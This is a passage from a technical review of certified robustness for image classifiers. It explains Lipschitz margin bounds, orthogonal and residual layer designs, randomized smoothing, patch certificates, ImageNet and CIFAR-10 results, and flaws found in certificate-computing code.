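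Suppose the predicted class leads the runner-up by a gap m, and an attacker changes the image by a distance r. The logits then move by at most Lr in total. The attacker does the most damage by splitting this movement equally between lowering the leading logit and raising the runner-up's. Each moves by Lr/√2, because two equal movements of that size have a combined length of Lr. The gap therefore shrinks by at most 2 × Lr/√2 = √2 Lr, and the answer can't change as long as

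m > √2 L r, or equivalently r < m / (√2 L).

All other classes are further behind, so the same limit covers them.

For example, if a network with L = 1 gives "terrier" a logit of 1.30 and "spaniel" 1.00, the gap is 0.30 and the certified radius is 0.30/1.414 ≈ 0.212, or about 54/255. The image counts towards certified accuracy at the common radius of 36/255, which requires a gap of 0.20, but not at 72/255, which requires 0.40. If L were 10, the same logits would give a radius of about 5/255.

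A large gap guarantees little robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is small. Brau and colleagues plot the gap around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. In an ordinary ResNet-56, the gap falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

### Keeping the constant small

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is impractical, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Layer constants even slightly above 1 can make the bound large in a deep network. Thirty layers with a constant of 1.1 each give a bound of 1.1³⁰ ≈ 17, which would shrink the radius in the terrier example from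 54/255 to about 3/255.

The bound can also be far too loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two features and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they change nothing, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4.

Orthogonal layers avoid both problems. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any length, so its constant is exactly 1 and no direction shrinks. The difficulty is keeping the weights orthogonal while training changes them. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, let training adjust an unrestricted matrix V and compute the layer's weights from it:

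W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. This W is orthogonal whenever V has independent columns. If V is the single column (1, 2), the result is

W = [0.6, −0.8; −0.8, −0.6],

with the semicolon separating the rows. It turns (3, 4) into (−1.4, −4.8), and both have length 5.

Lipschitz networks usually use MinMax rather than ReLU as their activation function. ReLU never increases a distance, but it maps both (−2, 3) and (−1, 3) to (0, 3), so the output changes less than the Lipschitz constant allows. MinMax only sorts activations in pairs, so (−2, 3) becomes (3, −2) and keeps its length.

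Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because making each small filter orthogonal doesn't make the whole layer orthogonal. Lai and colleagues apply their formula after a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. This requires complex numbers and a lot of memory for large images. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) constructs ordinary filters that make the whole layer orthogonal, and reports that training on ImageNet is only about 10% slower than with unconstrained convolutions.

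### Skip connections and attention

A standard residual block computes x + g(x), where g contains several layers and activations. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K. With K = 1, twelve blocks give a bound of 2¹² = 4,096. The bound is exact only if g stretches its input in the direction the input already points, which is unlikely when there are many features. If g(x) = −0.5x, the bound is 1.5, but the block halves its input.

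Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, solved this with LiResNet, whose blocks compute

x + Conv(x).

The sum is a single convolution, so its constant can be estimated directly, without adding two bounds. The non-linear activation comes after the sum. The training loss includes the estimated constant and favours correct answers with a large enough gap, so training keeps the constant from growing too large.

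Three designs were also compared on CIFAR-10 with the same training method and number of channels. With 12 blocks, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 59.2% for a network without skip connections, 60.0% for a standard residual network and 66.3% for LiResNet. With 18 blocks, the network without skip connections failed to train, while LiResNet improved slightly to 66.6%. The architecture clearly improves certified accuracy, although part of the gain comes from a tighter proof rather than a network that is harder to fool.

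Other designs keep skip connections 1-Lipschitz by construction. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) describes two such blocks. One outputs a weighted average of x and g(x), and the other applies g to half of the channels and copies the rest. Both blocks are 1-Lipschitz if g is.

Self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies features by weights that depend on those features. Non-local denoising blocks that multiply features together have a similar problem. In the dot-product version, doubling every feature multiplies the smoothed output by eight, so no single constant holds for all inputs. The mean-filter version is easier to handle because it adds a linear function of x to x, as a LiResNet block does. Researchers have built Lipschitz substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of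 convolutional networks.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

LiResNet gave the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet. Later networks have improved on it, but certified accuracy remains low even at small radii. The table uses a Euclidean radius of 36/255, about 0.14.

| Network | Weights | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 2023 | 86 million | none | 45.6% | 35.0% |
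| LiResNet with orthogonal dense layers, 2024 | 83 million | 2 million | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | none | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1 billion | none | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 2 billion | none | 57.0% | 41.2% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76% of clean images right, almost 20 points more than even the best of these networks. Restricting the constant limits what a network can learn. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023), which describes the network in the second row, notes that such networks often fail to fit even their training data.

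One approach adds large dense layers to the network and generated images to the training data. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 was 69.2% with real images alone and 78.1% with three generated images for every real one. The proposed explanation is that generated images are easier to classify on average, so the network uses less of its limited capacity on unusual examples.

Extra data explains much of the progress on ImageNet too. In Lai and colleagues' tests, adding 2 million generated images raised certified accuracy by 3.1 points for both LiResNet and BRONet. They also added BRONet's changes one at a time, without generated images. A new loss raised certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6%, a different pooling layer raised it to 37.1%, and the orthogonal reflector layers in the paper's title raised it to 37.6%. The reflector layers therefore contributed 0.5 of the 2.3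 points, and the loss contributed 1.3. The loss stops rewarding a larger gap on images where the gap is already comfortable, which leaves more capacity for the other images.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) replaces convolutions with a simpler operation. Each block shifts some channels by one position up, down, left or right, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. A shift that wraps around the edges only rearranges the numbers in a vector, so it preserves the vector's length. The training algorithm keeps the weight matrices orthogonal at each update, so the network does not have to rebuild them from other parameters at every pass.

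These changes made it practical to train much larger networks. The largest LipNeXt has about 23 times as many weights as BRONet, but its certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of BRONet trained with generated images. Its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher. The ImageNet comparison has no LipNeXt of BRONet's size, so it doesn't separate the effect of the design from the effect of scale. On CIFAR-10, where the two networks were similar in size and trained without generated images, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 0.6 points higher at a radius of 36/255 and 3.4 points higher at 108/255.

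Certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. BRONet with generated images drops from 40.7% at 36/255 to 30.3% at 72/255 and 21.6% at 108/255. For a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate 2-billion-weight LipNeXt, which reached 22.4% certified accuracy and 41.0% on clean images. LiResNet reached 14.2% certified accuracy and 18.8% on clean images.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can certify almost any classifier without changing its layers. It classifies many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and returns the class with the most votes. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much.

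If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the two leading classes have probabilities p_A and p_B of winning a vote, the certified radius is

(σ/2) × ( Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. Brau and colleagues show that this is also a Lipschitz certificate. After the conversion by Ψ⁻¹, each averaged class probability has a constant of 1/σ, whatever the original network looks like.

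Smoothing has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee can be wrong, typically with a probability of 0.1%. The larger problem is computation. According to Hu and colleagues, certifying one image takes 100,000 forward passes, so the full ImageNet validation set would take 5 billion, as much computation as about 1,300 epochs of ordinary training. Researchers usually certify only 500 images, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points. LiResNet certifies all 50,000 in less than a minute. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports making smoothing nearly ten times faster by approximating the effect of the noise, but that is still much slower than LiResNet.

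Smoothing often certifies more images than Lipschitz networks do. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* compares the two on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.25, the best smoothing method certified 79.3% of images and the Lipschitz network certified 69.5%. At a radius of 1, the figures were 39.8% and 35.1%.

### Certificates against patches

An attacker with a sticker can change the pixels in one small area of an image as much as they like but can't change the rest. Euclidean certificates are of little use against this attack because the change is too large. Designers instead limit how far the sticker's influence can spread inside the network.

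A feature's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In most deep networks, late features have receptive fields that cover much of the image, so one patch can alter nearly all of them. *PatchGuard* (2020) uses networks with small receptive fields, such as BagNet, a ResNet-50 in which 1×1 filters replace many of the 3×3 ones. In one version of BagNet, each feature depends on a square 17 pixels wide.

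If these squares are 8 pixels apart in a 224-pixel image, there are 26 × 26 = 676 of them. A patch 32 pixels wide overlaps at most 6 × 6 = 36 squares, wherever it is placed. If each square casts one vote, an attacker can switch at most 36 votes from the correct class to a rival, which narrows the lead by at most 72. An image with 300 votes for the correct class and 200 for the runner-up would therefore keep its label, with at least 264 votes against at most 236.

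Real features produce scores instead of single votes, so a patch could make a few scores very large. PatchGuard therefore masks suspicious features before combining the rest. According to *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), its successor PatchGuard++ detects patch attacks from the features and improves both clean and provable accuracy. DetectorGuard, from the same group, extends the guarantees to object detectors, protecting against patches meant to hide an object.

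Small receptive fields make it harder to recognise large shapes. The BagNet with 17-pixel receptive fields and AlexNet, a network from 2012, have similar top-5 accuracy on ImageNet (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest scores). A patch certificate also does not cover faint changes spread over the whole image.

### Why the scores are not comparable

The best AutoAttack score on ImageNet is about 71%, while the best certified accuracy in the table is 41.2%. The AutoAttack score is an upper bound on robust accuracy and the certified score is a lower bound, but more importantly, the two scores cover image changes of different sizes.

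A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If an attacker changes every value by the full 4/255, the Euclidean length of the change is

√150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 388 × 0.0157 ≈ 6.09.

This is 43 times the usual certified radius of 36/255 and six times the larger radius of 1. Going the other way, a certificate guarantees a per-value budget equal to its radius divided by 388:

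| Euclidean radius | Guaranteed budget per value |
|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.09/255 |
| 1 | 0.66/255 |
| 6.09 | 4/255 |

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes this kind of conversion as a leading way to obtain per-value guarantees from smoothing. It works poorly for large images because the square root in the conversion grows with the number of values. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all vote for the same class, smoothing can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A radius of 6.09 would need σ ≈ 1.6, which is larger than the whole range from black to white.

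A radius of 36/255 also allows some changes that a budget of 4/255 forbids, such as changing a single value by 36 units. Comparing results under the same kind of limit removes part of the problem. Singh and colleagues' ViT-B kept 56.3% accuracy under attack at a Euclidean length of 2, whereas LipNeXt certifies 22.4% at a length of 1. The gap is still large, but it reflects both the different networks and the difference between testing with an attack and proving robustness.

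The two kinds of score are best compared on the same network and at the same radii. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* reports both for its networks on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes and smaller images.

| Data and radius | Certified accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 78.1% | 82.3% | 4.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, 72/255 | 66.6% | 76.4% | 9.8 points |
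| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 53.5% | 69.6% | 16.1 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 37.0% | 42.9% | 5.9 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 72/255 | 26.8% | 38.1% | 11.3 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 108/255 | 18.6% | 33.7% | 15.1 points |

True robustness lies between the two columns. They are close at 36/255 but about 15 points apart at 108/255. Some of the images in that gap may be robust even though the proof is too loose to show it, and others may have adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

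### Errors in the certificates

If the proof is valid, certified accuracy cannot exceed attacked accuracy on the same images at the same radius, so an attack is a useful check on the code that computes certificates. Tobler and colleagues found flaws in the reference code for GloRo, the training method behind LiResNet. In one example from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), the network's weights were so small that rounding produced a Lipschitz constant of 0, so the code certified every answer at every radius. Brau and colleagues describe another case, in which the code certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58 even though attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

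Some errors are less extreme. The power method, which LiResNet uses to estimate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the constant and makes the certified radius too large. Boissin and colleagues found that a published activation function had a constant of √2 instead of 1. Ten layers with that mistake would raise the bound to (√2)¹⁰ = 32, so the correct certified radii would be 32 times smaller than reported.

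Even correct code may issue false certificates, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic and the networks round their numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) shows that someone who controls the weights can exploit this to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images, even from a formally verified certifier. It also presents a certifier that accounts for rounding, tested on dense networks. Most of these failures need deliberately chosen weights, so they don't imply that the ImageNet results are wrong. However, LipNeXt is more exposed to rounding error than most, because it trains with low-precision numbers and approximate weight updates, and restores exact orthogonality only once per epoch.
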